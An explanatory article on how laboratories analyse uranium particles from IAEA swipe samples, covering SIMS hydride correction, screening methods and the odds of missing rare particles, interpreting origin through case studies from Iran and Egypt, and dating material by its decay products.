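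A SIMS search detects uranium at any enrichment, so it represents the whole particle population better than fission tracks do, but it uses up the particle. The two methods can be combined if the fission-track film does not interfere with the SIMS measurement. Lehto and colleagues tried SIMS on a particle from such a film but could not remove the collodion covering it. JAEA (2014) later developed a way to locate particles by their tracks before measuring them with SIMS.

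### Molecules with the mass of uranium-236

The beam also knocks off molecules, some of which weigh almost the same as the uranium isotopes. A molecule of lead-208 and silicon-28 has a mass of 235.953, compared with 236.046 for uranium-236. Separating the two requires a resolving power (the mass divided by the smallest difference the instrument can distinguish) of about 2,500. The most troublesome molecule is a hydride, uranium-235 with a hydrogen atom attached, which has a mass of 236.052. Separating it from uranium-236 requires a resolving power of about 38,000, and Willingham and colleagues note that practically no ions get through even a large instrument at that setting.

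Analysts therefore estimate the hydride and subtract it. Uranium-238 also picks up hydrogen, and its hydride appears at mass 239, where a particle without plutonium gives no other signal. Hydrogen attaches to both isotopes at the same rate because they are chemically alike. If M is the number of ions counted at each mass, then

uranium-236 = M236 − M235 × (M239 / M238)

Suppose the beam consumes 10 billion uranium atoms, roughly a particle a micrometre across, and the instrument counts 1% of them. Suppose also that one uranium ion in 1,000 carries a hydrogen atom. The counts for three particles would be approximately:

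| | 90% enriched, 0.33% uranium-236 | 90% enriched, no uranium-236 | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass 235 | 90,000,000 | 90,000,000 | 720,000 |
| Mass 238 | 9,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 99,300,000 |
| Mass 239 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 99,300 |
| Mass 236 | 420,000 | 90,000 | 720 |
| Hydride to subtract | 90,000 | 90,000 | 720 |
| Uranium-236 left | 330,000 ± 1,150 | 0 ± 1,000 | 0 ± 27 |

In the first particle, the correction removes about a fifth of the signal and leaves a result with an uncertainty of 0.35%. In the second, the analyst can conclude only that uranium-236 makes up less than about 0.003% of the uranium, a limit set at three times the uncertainty. The limit for natural uranium is nearly 40 times lower. Highly enriched uranium is harder to measure because it produces over 100 times as much hydride at mass 236 and has much less uranium-238 from which to estimate the hydride.

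Simons and Fassett (2017) calculated these limits in *Measurement of uranium-236 in particles by secondary ion mass spectrometry* for an instrument that measures one mass at a time. For a 93% enriched particle of this size, they found a limit of 0.0074% with one hydride per 1,000 ions and 0.0023% with one per 10,000. Reaching 0.0001% would require fewer than two hydrides per 10 million ions. A particle more than 7.5 micrometres across would also make that limit possible, but such particles are rare and take a very long time to consume.

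SIMS can readily confirm that highly enriched uranium came from reprocessed fuel, in which uranium-236 typically exceeds 0.1%, but it cannot rule out a much smaller share of uranium-236 in a micrometre-sized particle. To check their calculations, Simons and Fassett measured one particle of a certified 90% enriched material nine times. They obtained 0.3320% uranium-236, and the certified value was 0.3327%.

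Much of the hydrogen comes from the graphite disc. On graphite, the hydride ratio fell from over one in 100 to nearly one in 10,000 as the beam wore a particle away. On silicon, it soon dropped to about one in 100,000. For particles enriched to 3%, switching to silicon cut the average uncertainty in uranium-236 from 23% of the true value to 12%. But the uranium signal on silicon rose and fell sharply, which could distort measurements that record the isotopes one at a time. A beam of three-atom oxygen ions also produces less hydride on graphite, according to *Recent Advances in Uranium Particle Analyses by LG-SIMS*.

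The correction fails if the particle contains plutonium-239. If the plutonium added 1,000 counts at mass 239 in the first column, the formula would subtract 100,000 instead of 90,000 and understate the uranium-236 by 3%. Plutonium-239 with a hydrogen atom also appears at the mass of plutonium-240, and its amount can't be measured separately at another mass. *Time-dependent hydride correction for accurate 240Pu/239Pu isotopic ratio measurements* (2026) describes a correction for this. The paper also reports measuring uranium and plutonium together in particles of mixed-oxide fuel, and distinguishing these from pure uranium and pure plutonium particles on the same disc.

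NAUTILUS, an instrument at the US Naval Research Laboratory, breaks up the molecules instead. It accelerates the ions through 300,000 volts into argon gas, where collisions destroy all but about one molecule in 100,000, but about 60% of the uranium ions are also lost. Willingham and colleagues measured as little as three atoms of uranium-236 per million uranium atoms without correction. Their reference particles were enriched to at most 3.3%, though, so the test did not cover the highly enriched material for which the correction works worst.

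Thermal ionisation produces less uranium hydride than SIMS, but it still produces some. *Revised MTE-TIMS Method for the Detection and Correction of Uranium Hydride* (Mundl-Petermeier, Koepf and Boulyga, 2024) describes a change to the IAEA's thermal-ionisation procedure that corrects for the hydride in highly enriched uranium with very little uranium-236.

### Why the large instrument changed practice

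The IAEA received its large-geometry SIMS in 2010. The instrument bends ions along a path with a radius of 585 mm, which spreads neighbouring masses farther apart. A smaller instrument can remove lead molecules only by narrowing its slits, which also blocks uranium ions. The large one removes lead molecules while losing few uranium ions, which is important when a particle holds only a few picograms of uranium.

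Its other advantage is that five detectors can count uranium-234, uranium-235, uranium-236, uranium-238 and the hydride at the same time. With one detector, Hedberg and colleagues spent 160 seconds of a 12-minute measurement on mass 236. With five they spent 668 seconds on it, collecting about four times as many ions at the same beam strength. That should halve the random error, and the results from reference particles enriched to 1% fit:

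| Isotope | Scatter with one detector | Scatter with five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234 | 2.55% | 1.46% |
| Uranium-235 | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| Uranium-236 | 2.60% | 1.14% |

The uranium-235 measurement hardly improves because the isotope already gives plenty of counts. The five detectors also drift at different rates, so Hedberg and colleagues preferred to measure uranium-235 and uranium-238 on the same detector and the rest simultaneously.

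Reference particles are larger and cleaner than those in inspection samples. On inspection particles a few micrometres across, the laboratory in Karlsruhe measured uranium-235 with uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.3% and uranium-234 with uncertainties of 0.4 to 3%. Its detection limit for uranium-236 was 1 to 20 parts per million for enrichments up to 20%. These figures are close to the limit set by counting statistics for a micrometre-sized particle, so better detectors would improve them little. Smaller particles would give worse results.

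IAEA staff reported in Poths, Sangely and Siegmund (2014), *Application of LG-SIMS to Uranium Particles Analysis for IAEA Safeguards*, that the new LG-SIMS instrument had helped them find rare particles and measure more particles per sample. *Improved particle location and isotopic screening measurements* reports that automated searches were much faster and better than earlier ones, especially on the LG-SIMS instrument.

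### Shape and elements

An electron microscope shows a particle's shape and the elements in it, but cannot measure isotopes. Heavy atoms scatter more of the electron beam back, so uranium grains look bright against ordinary dust. The beam also makes the particle emit X-rays, which distinguish uranium from lead and can reveal fluorine left over from uranium hexafluoride.

Microscopy consumes almost none of the particle, so it should come before SIMS. In *Microscopic studies of spherical particles for nuclear safeguards*, Donohue, Ciurapinski and colleagues (2008) followed that order with spheres 9 to 12 micrometres across from a swipe taken at a nuclear plant. They examined the spheres under an electron microscope, found them again under an optical one and moved them. They then eroded one sphere with SIMS to look for uranium in its core, and cut another open with an ion beam to examine the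 inside. This takes far more work per particle than a routine search, so it suits a few unusual grains that composition alone does not explain.

### Lasers and plasmas

In laser ablation, a laser pulse vaporises a particle where it lies, and a stream of gas carries the vapour into a plasma mass spectrometer. The method needs neither a reactor nor a vacuum chamber for the sample. *Are Polyatomic Interferences, Cross Contamination, Mixing-Effect, etc., Obstacles* (2014) examined whether laser ablation was ready for routine use. The main doubts are that interfering molecules form in the plasma too, vapour from one particle can contaminate the next, and a laser spot can cover two particles at once.

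In *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles*, Chasse (2025) interviewed three Oak Ridge chemists about a method their laboratory used in 2024. The laboratory analysed the light from the laser flash while the vapour went to the mass spectrometer. The light showed how much fluorine a particle contained and the spectrometer measured its uranium isotopes, so a single shot linked the isotopes to the chemistry of an enrichment plant.

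The same interview covers single-particle plasma analysis, in which the instrument sprays a liquid containing suspended particles into the plasma. Each particle produces a separate, short burst of ions. A time-of-flight spectrometer suits such bursts because it records every mass almost at once, by pushing all the ions and timing their arrival, with lighter ones arriving first. The Oak Ridge chemists tested the method on uranium particles about a micrometre across and measured thousands within minutes. The scatter in the uranium-235 ratio was 2% at best, and the uranium-238 signal exceeded the range in which the detector responds linearly.

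The chemists say that the method can separate depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium, but that two isotope ratios must differ by roughly a factor of ten to be distinguishable. The ratios for natural uranium and 4% enriched fuel differ by a factor of less than six, while those for natural and 90% enriched uranium differ by more than 1,000 times. The method therefore looks better suited to flagging highly enriched particles than to checking a plant's declared enrichment. It is not sensitive enough for the rarest isotopes. The chemists see it as a screening tool, with thermal ionisation or SIMS used for the particles that matter. They plan to try an instrument with several detectors. *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026) argues for similar work because existing methods are slow and expensive, and few laboratories have access to neutrons.

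Another Oak Ridge method samples dust directly from the swipe. In *Mapping of uranium particles on J-type swipes with microextraction-ICP-MS*, Bradley, Burleson and colleagues (2024) pressed a small probe against the cellulose discs that inspectors use in hot cells and to check their own clothing. The probe seals off an oval of 2 by 4 mm, washes it with dilute nitric acid and sends the liquid to a plasma mass spectrometer. Mapping 34 spots took about 45 minutes and covered 74% of the disc. The map distinguished natural from depleted uranium particles that the chemists had placed on the discs, even in neighbouring spots. The measured uranium-235 ratios were within 5% of the reference values. Most ratios for the rarer isotopes were within 9%, although one for uranium-236 was 23% too low.

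The test particles were 5 to 20 micrometres across, so even the smallest had over 100 times the mass of a micrometre-sized one. Each disc held at most ten. If a disc carried 5,000 uranium particles, each spot would contain about 100, and the acid would mix their uranium, giving an average isotope ratio. In one test, a spot with one natural and one depleted particle gave a ratio between those of the two particles. A laboratory could still use the method to choose which part of a swipe to search more closely.

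### How the methods compare

| Method | Particle size | Precision | Pace | Reactor | Favours enriched particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission tracks with thermal ionisation | Below 1 micrometre | Highest | Weeks or months for a set | Yes | Yes |
| Large-geometry SIMS | Below 1 micrometre | Uranium-235 to 0.1–0.3%, uranium-234 to 0.4–3% in larger particles | Thousands located in 8–10 hours, about 5 an hour measured fully | No | No |
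| Laser with plasma | About 1 micrometre | Depends on the spectrometer | Many particles in minutes | No | No |
| Single-particle plasma, time of flight | About 1 micrometre in tests | Uranium-235 ratio to 2% at best | Thousands in minutes | No | No |
| Direct mapping of a swipe | 5–20 micrometres in tests | Uranium-235 ratio within 5% | One small disc in 45 minutes | No | No |

*Comparison of AMS, TIMS, and SIMS techniques for determining uranium isotope ratios* tested several methods on particles 1 to 7 micrometres across. The average background at mass 235, measured with no uranium present, was 7.8 counts per second for fission tracks with thermal ionisation and 2.2 for SIMS. Both backgrounds are minor for a natural uranium particle 1 micrometre across, which would give about 1,300 counts per second at that mass during a 12-minute measurement that detects 1% of its atoms. A natural uranium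 particle 0.3 micrometres across would give about 35, and the larger background would equal about a fifth of that signal.

For an enrichment plant, large-geometry SIMS is the better first choice because it shows the range of enrichments on the swipe within a day or so. The slower fission-track method is worth using when a few highly enriched particles may lie among many natural ones, or when the answer depends on a precise measurement of a rare isotope.

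### The chance of missing a rare particle

If p is the chance that a laboratory finds any given highly enriched particle, and the swipe carries k of them, the chance of missing them all is (1 − p)^k. Willingham and colleagues describe a search that handles more than 5,000 particles per sample as high-throughput, so suppose a swipe carries 5,000 uranium particles:

| Search | Chance of missing 1 highly enriched particle | Chance of missing all of 10 |
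|---|---|---|
| Measure 40 at random | 99.2% | 92% |
| Measure 400 at random | 92% | 43% |
| Scan every particle on a disc that received half the dust | 50% | 0.1% |

Measuring a few dozen random particles, however precisely, is very unlikely to find a rare one. A rough scan of every particle on the disc does far better, but it cannot find a particle that stayed on the cloth. Preparing a second disc from the same cloth may help more than measuring the first one longer.

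A rough measurement is enough to detect highly enriched uranium. If the scan counts 1,000 uranium ions from each particle, a natural particle gives about seven ions of uranium-235 and a 90% enriched one gives about 900. If the software flags every particle with 20 or more uranium-235 ions, about one in four discs with 5,000 natural particles would produce a false alarm by chance, which a second measurement would reveal. The software would also flag nearly every particle enriched to 4%, but it would usually miss one enriched to 1%, which would give only about ten uranium-235 ions.

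Fission tracks can improve the odds of picking an enriched particle because the analyst chooses the densest clusters. A natural particle would have to be 5 micrometres across to produce as many tracks as a 90% enriched particle 1 micrometre across. If the cloth carries fewer than 40 natural particles that large, the enriched one should be among the 40 densest clusters. A 90% enriched particle of 0.2 micrometres would not stand out from the natural ones unless the analyst also compared particle sizes.

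The Finnish trial shows that analysts can miss highly enriched particles that are on a swipe. One of the IAEA's test swipes contained natural, low-enriched and highly enriched particles. Lehto and colleagues cut out and measured five particles from it by the fission-track method, and none was highly enriched. They also searched pieces of the test swipes by hand with a small SIMS instrument and found only natural particles. Most of the particles were under a micrometre across, and the beam used them up before the analysts could measure them. Lehto and colleagues blamed limited time, inefficient preparation and the lack of an automatic search.

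### Automatic searches and mixed particles

An automatic search can also report the wrong enrichment, because the beam may hit two particles lying close together. If a 90% enriched particle a micrometre across touches a natural one twice as wide, measuring them together gives about 11%. The software would still flag the pair, but the reported enrichment would match neither particle and might suggest material that the plant never made.

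Tomita, Tomita and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles*, measured how often mixing between particles causes errors, using test samples made from reference powders. Mixing made 22.5% of the results wrong when analysts chose the particles by hand and 57.5% when the conventional automatic method chose them. After the team moved individual particles apart under an electron microscope, the SIMS instrument measured 40 particles overnight without supervision, and every result agreed with the reference values. This saves analysts' time, but someone still has to select and move the particles. The error rates also depend on how crowded a disc is, so a lightly loaded inspection sample might produce fewer errors than these test samples.

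The electron microscope can do more of the search. *Development of correlated FIB-ToF-SIMS and SEM-AM methods* (2026) describes a workflow from two Australian universities. An automated electron microscope searches for uranium-bearing grains, a time-of-flight SIMS examines them, and a large-geometry SIMS measures their isotopes. The workflow identified enriched particles and recorded their shape and accompanying elements, information that a SIMS search alone would largely miss.

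Laboratories need particles of known composition to test such searches, and by 2025 only two certified types existed, according to the Oak Ridge chemists. Hammerich (2024), in *Characterization of Uranium Oxide Microparticles for Quality Control in Nuclear Safeguards Applications*, used automated SIMS to check new batches that a German research centre had made for the IAEA. The scans confirmed the number of particles on each disc and found no uranium of a different composition. The particles stayed stable for more than a year in dry argon, but those kept in air saturated with water changed too much to serve as a reference.

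## Deciding where a particle came from

Once a laboratory has measured a particle's isotopes, the IAEA has to decide whether the particle came from work done where inspectors found it, and whether the state had declared that work. Dust travels on clothes, containers and second-hand machines, so a particle could have come from a secret plant or arrived on an imported pump. Analysts narrow the possibilities by examining the particle's chemistry, its enrichment, its uranium-234 and uranium-236 content, and the other particles found with it.

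### Is the uranium natural or processed?

Analysts need a particle's chemical form to decide where it came from only if its isotopic ratio is natural, but small measurement errors can make that hard to tell. An instrument that detects 1% of the atoms in a natural uranium particle 0.3 micrometres across counts about 25,000 uranium-235 atoms, with a random error of about 0.6%. Among a thousand such particles, about 20 will appear at least 1.3% richer in uranium-235 than natural uranium by chance. One slightly high result is therefore weak evidence of enrichment, and analysts need a group of them.

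A sample's chemical and isotopic composition together can show what kind of work produced it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) describes waste samples from a Tehran laboratory that contained signs of depleted uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate in making uranium hexafluoride. Iran had said it had never tested this conversion step with nuclear material, even on a laboratory scale. After the finding, it admitted to experiments in the 1990s using depleted uranium that it had earlier reported as lost during processing.

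Processed uranium can also come from outside the nuclear industry. Syria, for example, said uranium particles found at one of its buildings had come from the missiles that destroyed it.

### Does the enrichment match the declaration?

The comparison has to cover everything the state has declared, including imported fuel and past work. Finding a maximum enrichment below the declared one does not contradict the declaration, because the inspectors may have missed the most enriched particles. In August 2007 Iran said that its main plant at Natanz had reached 4.8% enrichment, but the highest enrichment in swipes from the cascades was 3.7%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2007). By November the highest result had risen to 4.0% (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2007). The inspectors planned to settle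 the figure by measuring the uranium itself during the yearly stocktaking.

### Do the rare isotopes fit the claimed feed?

Analysts can treat uranium-236 as a sign of reactor uranium only if they know how much of it is normal. Zsigrai and colleagues give the commercial limit for natural uranium feed as 20 micrograms of uranium-236 per gram of uranium, which is 0.28% of the weight of the uranium-235. A cascade enriches uranium-236 less strongly than uranium-235 because uranium-236 is heavier, so the ratio of uranium-236 to uranium-235 cannot rise during enrichment. If a plant used feed within the limit, its 54% enriched product would contain at most 0.28% of 54%, or about 0.15% uranium-236. A higher share means the feed contained more reactor uranium than commercial grade allows.

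Uranium-232 would be a useful second check, but particles are too small for this test. Some of the items that Zsigrai and colleagues measured had about 100 times more uranium-232 than others of similar enrichment, and these also had exceptionally high uranium-236. Based on their estimate of uranium-232's share in used power-reactor fuel, a grain one micrometre across would contain only 5 to 75 atoms of it.

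Uranium-234 can help identify the feed too. If an operator enriched the waste from an earlier run, the product would contain less uranium-234 than usual for its enrichment, because the first run had already removed a larger share of the uranium-234 than of the uranium-235.

### What pattern do the particles form?

Analysts also look at the whole set of particles:

| Pattern | Likely source | Alternative to check |
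|---|---|---|
| One narrow cluster | One batch of material, such as fuel | Dust that a visitor or container brought from elsewhere |
| A spread from depleted uranium up to a maximum | A cascade fed with natural uranium | Equipment from another plant, or a plant next door |
| Several separate clusters | A plant that enriches in steps | Batches or parts from different places |
| A straight line between two compositions | A mixture in varying proportions | Neighbouring particles that the instrument measured together |

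A set of particles with no depleted uranium is evidence against a cascade fed with natural uranium, but it does not rule out one fed with enriched uranium. In 2023, Iran fed uranium enriched to 5% into cascades at its underground Fordow plant, and the waste was still enriched to as much as 2%.

### Mixing lines

Suppose that a fraction f of the uranium in a particle came from source A and the rest from source B. The share x of any isotope in the mixture is

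x = f × xA + (1 − f) × xB

and rearranging gives the fraction from source A:

f = (x − xB) / (xA − xB)

The same f applies to every isotope, so if an analyst plots the share of uranium-236 against the share of uranium-235 for many particles, mixtures of A and B fall on a straight line between the two sources. Mixtures of three sources fall within a triangle with the sources at its corners.

Suppose that inspectors find a particle enriched to 36% at a site that has declared only uranium enriched to 90%. The operator says that the particle is a mixture of the declared material with natural uranium. The declared uranium contains 0.80% uranium-234 and 0.40% uranium-236, while the natural uranium contains 0.0054% uranium-234 and no uranium-236. Then

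f = (36 − 0.711) / (90 − 0.711) = 0.395

so the declared material would have supplied 39.5% of the uranium. The other isotopes then have to fit as well:

| | Uranium-235 | Uranium-234 | Uranium-236 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared material | 90% | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| Natural uranium | 0.711% | 0.0054% | 0 |
| Predicted mixture | 36% | 0.32% | 0.16% |

A measurement of 0.16% uranium-236 would be consistent with this mixture, but 0.05%, with an uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points, would rule it out. Even a good match does not prove that mixing occurred, since a cascade with the right feed could make uranium of the same composition. Accidental mixing should also scatter other particles along the line, with some close to the declared material, whereas a tight cluster at 36% looks more like a single batch.

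The IAEA used an argument of this kind on particles from used-fuel containers at a waste store in Karaj, Iran. Iran said that leaking fuel from the Tehran research reactor had contaminated the containers, but the enrichment of the particles did not match that of the fuel. In 2007 the IAEA estimated that the reactor's cooling water had contained enough natural uranium to dilute the fuel to the enrichment measured in the particles. It also calculated the particles' burn-up, a measure of how far the reactor had used up the fuel, and for most of them the result matched Iran's records. Dilution does not invalidate this check, because natural uranium adds little uranium-235 or uranium-236. In the example above, the uranium-236 is 0.44% of the uranium-235 both before and after mixing.

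### Natanz and Kalaye Electric

The best-documented dispute over where particles came from began in Iran in 2003. In February, Iran acknowledged that it was building two centrifuge plants at Natanz, after outside reports led the IAEA to ask about them. It also said that the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, had made centrifuge parts, but that nobody had tested centrifuges with nuclear material there or anywhere else in the country.

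Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at Kalaye Electric in March. By the time Iran let them in that August, it had moved the equipment and renovated one of the buildings, so they could no longer swipe the machines in place. The dust still contained low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared material, and the IAEA raised the results with Iranian officials in September. Inspectors also found highly enriched particles at the pilot plant at Natanz.

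Iran said the uranium had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. It had bought drawings and parts for the P-1, an early centrifuge design, through a secret supply network. It said two shipments in 1994 and 1996 had brought parts for 500 machines. In October 2003 it admitted feeding small amounts of uranium hexafluoride into centrifuges at Kalaye Electric in 1999 and 2002, but said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% in centrifuges.

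This claim had consequences that the IAEA could test. Highly enriched particles should be on the imported parts, or on things that had touched them, and their composition should match the supplier's uranium. By November 2004 inspectors had taken about 300 samples wherever Iran said that people had made, handled or stored centrifuge parts. The main results pointed in different directions:

| What the IAEA found | How it bears on Iran's claim |
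|---|---|
| Imported parts carried low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, but Iranian-made parts mostly low-enriched | Supports it |
| Many particles at about 54% were on imported parts and on rotors that contained them | Supports it |
| The pilot plant's chemical traps held 54% particles before the plant had started | Supports it, because the plant could not have made them |
| Samples linked to the imported parts reached about 70%, with practically no depleted uranium | Supports it, unless a secret cascade had used enriched feed |
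| Particles at about 36% were mainly in one room at Kalaye Electric and on machines moved from there | Weakens it, because dust from imported parts should have spread more widely |
| Many particles had raised uranium-236, as did results from the likely supplier country, but at a different level | Neither confirms nor refutes it |

The 36% uranium was the hardest to explain. In February 2004 the IAEA said that the contamination in the room suggested "more than just trace quantities", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* reported. The particles clustered between 32% and 38% and outnumbered those of any other enrichment in the workshop, so random mixing is unlikely and a separate batch of material is more plausible. The IAEA was still considering whether Iran had imported uranium without declaring it.

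Iranian-made parts should not have carried enriched uranium from abroad. The IAEA thought Iran might have made them in fairly clean conditions, and that quality-control equipment also used on imported parts had then transferred particles to them. This was plausible because balancing machines from Kalaye Electric did carry enriched uranium. But it made Iran's claim that the particles came from abroad harder to disprove, since shared tools could carry particles to almost any surface.

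### The comparison with Pakistan

The IAEA needed uranium from Pakistan, where the parts had come from, though its 2004 report did not name the country. Information from Pakistan suggested that not all the highly enriched particles in Iran came from there. The IAEA could not rely on a supplier state's data about itself, so it asked to take its own samples from centrifuges and parts in Pakistan. It also took samples at three places in another country where Iran said the parts had been stored in the mid-1990s. In principle, dating the uranium could also have tested whether it was older than the shipments.

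In November 2004 the IAEA judged that the evidence "tends, on balance, to support" Iran's account of much of the contamination. It was still investigating possible secret enrichment in Iran, undeclared uranium imports, and contaminated equipment from suppliers it did not know about. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, later credited Pakistan's active cooperation with good progress. In the *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, he applied the same phrase to most of the highly enriched particles.

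An Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005), put the finding more strongly. It cited an unnamed Western diplomat as confirming that tests had traced the highly enriched uranium to imported equipment. The IAEA's own report a few weeks later was narrower. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the agency attributed most of the highly enriched particles to parts from Pakistan but could not reach a definite conclusion about the rest or about the low-enriched ones.

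The IAEA (2006) reported no further progress that November on where the remaining particles came from, and early in 2007 it still described the question as unresolved. Another question had arisen from equipment at a technical university in Tehran, where inspectors took swipe samples in January 2006 and found a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium. A former head of Iran's Physics Research Centre had bought the equipment. The IAEA asked to sample other items that the centre had bought and to interview another former head, but by August 2007 Iran had agreed to neither.

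That month Iran and the IAEA negotiated a plan for closing their outstanding disputes. The plan listed the university particles as the only remaining contamination issue, on the grounds that the evidence tended to support a foreign origin for the highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's accompanying report described no new measurements of the low-enriched particles or of the unexplained highly enriched ones. Negotiation had shortened the list of contamination issues, but the agency had not publicly explained every particle. In September the agency sent Iran written questions about the university equipment, and in November it expected answers and access within weeks.

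The evidence for a foreign source is strongest for the 54% particles, which inspectors found on the imported parts and in a plant that had never run. The evidence is weaker for the 36% particles. Based on the published reports, the low-enriched uranium could have come from several sources, including Iran's own centrifuge tests.

### Fordow in January 2023

At Fordow everyone agreed that the particles came from the plant. On 21 January 2023 the IAEA discovered that Iran had connected two cascades of advanced centrifuges in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. The cascades were enriching uranium from 5% to 60%. The next day inspectors took swipes at the point where operators sample the product, and the laboratories found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, compared with about 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

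Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" when it began 60% production in November 2022 or when it replaced a feed cylinder. The mechanism is plausible because centrifuges keep separating the gas inside them if the flow of fresh feed falls or stops, so the gas near the product end becomes more enriched than intended.

The size of the jump was harder to accept. Reuters noted in *IAEA report says pressing Iran on enrichment to near bomb grade* (TimesLIVE, 2023) that such spikes can occur but that this one was relatively large. At 60% there are 1.5 atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-238, and at 83.7% there are about 5.1. The cascades had therefore raised the ratio about 28-fold from the 5% feed to 60%, and then by a further factor of 3.4.

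To check whether Iran had collected such material, inspectors sampled the product cylinder on 26 February. It had been filling since November, and its contents were still enriched to no more than 60%. The test is less sensitive than it sounds. From the production figures in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), the cylinder would have held about 20 kg of uranium hexafluoride by then. The mixing equation shows how much an addition at 83.7% would have changed it, if the rest was at exactly 60%:

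| Added to 20 kg at 60% | Average enrichment |
|---|---|
| 10 g at 83.7% | 60.01% |
| 100 g at 83.7% | 60.12% |
| 1 kg at 83.7% | 61.1% |

A kilogram would probably have been noticeable, but ordinary variations in the product could have hidden a hundred grams. The cylinder also could not contain anything that Iran had withdrawn elsewhere. The IAEA therefore also checked Iran's operating data against its own measurements, and said it would need a full stocktaking to confirm that Iran had diverted nothing from the plant.

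On 30 March the IAEA told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that the agency had no further questions at that stage. The agency had found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium enriched above 60%. Inspectors finished the stocktaking in early May, and the IAEA was still evaluating it at the end of that month.

These checks estimated how much material Iran might have made. They could not show whether an operator had let the enrichment rise on purpose, because a deliberate test lasting a few hours could leave the same particles as an accident. Either way, the particles showed that the cascades could briefly produce uranium close to weapons grade.

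### Inshas

Inspectors found particles of high-enriched and low-enriched uranium in 2007 and 2008 at Inshas, near Cairo, where Egypt has two small research reactors. The finding became public in 2009 through a restricted IAEA report, in which the agency said it had not yet identified the source (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). Egypt thought the particles might have come in on contaminated containers used to transport radioisotopes. The head of its atomic energy agency was more definite, telling journalists that the particles "must have come from those containers" (Daily News Egypt, *Uranium traces discovered in Egypt not unusual, says diplomat*).

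Public accounts of the enrichment differ. *UN agency looks at Egyptian uranium traces*, in The Irish Times, cites two diplomats who said it was above 20% but below weapons grade, while *Cairo worries as IAEA probes enriched uranium find*, in The Jerusalem Post, describes it as close to the level needed for nuclear missiles. Older research reactors in many countries run on uranium enriched to between 35% and 90%, according to The Irish Times, so an exact figure could help identify whose fuel the particles resembled.

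Egypt's explanation was reasonable because producers use enriched uranium to make radioisotopes, and a container that travels between many sites can pick up dust at any of them. Inspectors could test the explanation by swiping the containers and the rooms where workers opened them, and by comparing the particles with the suppliers' uranium. The IAEA planned more sampling nearby. The Jerusalem Post later reported that the agency was still not satisfied with Egypt's answer.

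Egypt's record also gave the IAEA reason to doubt that the country's account of its nuclear activities was complete. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency began an inquiry in 2004 after current and former Egyptian officials published papers that pointed to undeclared nuclear work. Egypt later searched its own stores and found more unreported nuclear material, including depleted uranium. These findings do not link the particles to secret enrichment.

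### What "not inconsistent" concedes

The IAEA's published conclusions use several phrases for how well a state's explanation fits the evidence:

| Wording | Explanation it was applied to | What the IAEA did |
|---|---|---|
| "Not technically plausible" | Iran's claim that leaking gas bottles had contaminated a storeroom above the Tehran reactor | Left the question open until new information appeared |
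| "Not inconsistent" | Leaking fuel at Karaj; enrichment fluctuations at Fordow | Closed the first case; asked nothing more for the time being in the second |
| "Tends, on balance, to support" | Contaminated imported parts in Iran | Went on investigating other explanations |
| "Consistent" | Iran's account of its plutonium experiments | Closed the question |

When the IAEA calls evidence "not inconsistent" with an explanation, it means only that it has found nothing that contradicts the explanation, not that the explanation is true or more likely than another. If an accidental spike and a deliberate test would each leave the same particles nine times out of ten, the particles are consistent with both and do not change the odds between them.

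Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it would be more likely under the first. If contaminated parts left no depleted uranium in eight cases out of ten, and a secret cascade left none in one case out of ten, finding none would multiply the odds in favour of contaminated parts by eight. "Tends, on balance, to support" is a reasonable description of such a result. The IAEA publishes no such probabilities, and in its reports on Iran it does not define how strong the evidence must be to justify one phrase rather than another.

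The agency can therefore close one case with a weaker phrase than it uses in another that it leaves open. At Karaj it had one limited question, which Iran's records answered. For the imported parts, the evidence supported Iran's account of many particles, but others remained unexplained, and the possible secret, an undeclared enrichment programme, was much larger.

The IAEA can also close a question about particles without settling what happened at a site. In May 2023 it closed its inquiry into uranium traces at Marivan, after Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium. *International Atomic Energy Agency Reports Seen by AP* (Liechtenstein, 2023) links the site to Iran's secret military nuclear programme of the early 2000s. The IAEA (2024) kept its assessment that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related work at Marivan.

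## Dating nuclear material

If the highly enriched uranium in Iran arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts, it must have been enriched before the last shipment in 1996. Analysts can test such a claim by measuring the uranium's age, meaning the time since it was last chemically purified. Purification removes the products of radioactive decay, which then build up again at a known rate. The age does not show when a particle arrived, since visitors can carry in decades-old dust on their clothes.

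### How a decay product becomes a clock

Every radioactive isotope has a decay constant λ, roughly the fraction of its atoms that decay in a year, which equals 0.693 divided by the half-life. Suppose that freshly purified material holds N1 atoms of a parent isotope and none of its decay product. The parent loses atoms by decay, while the product gains those atoms and loses some through its own decay:

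dN1/dt = −λ1 N1

dN2/dt = λ1 N1 − λ2 N2

The first equation gives N1 = N0 e^(−λ1 t), where N0 is the starting number. Putting this into the second and solving it gives

N2 = N0 × λ1/(λ2 − λ1) × (e^(−λ1 t) − e^(−λ2 t))

Dividing N2 by N1 removes N0, so the ratio R between the two isotopes depends only on time:

R = λ1/(λ2 − λ1) × (1 − e^(−(λ2 − λ1)t))

Solving for t gives the age:

t = 1/(λ1 − λ2) × ln(1 − R × (λ2 − λ1)/λ1)

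The analyst therefore does not need to know how much material the swipe picked up. For ages much shorter than both half-lives, the formula reduces to t = R/λ1.

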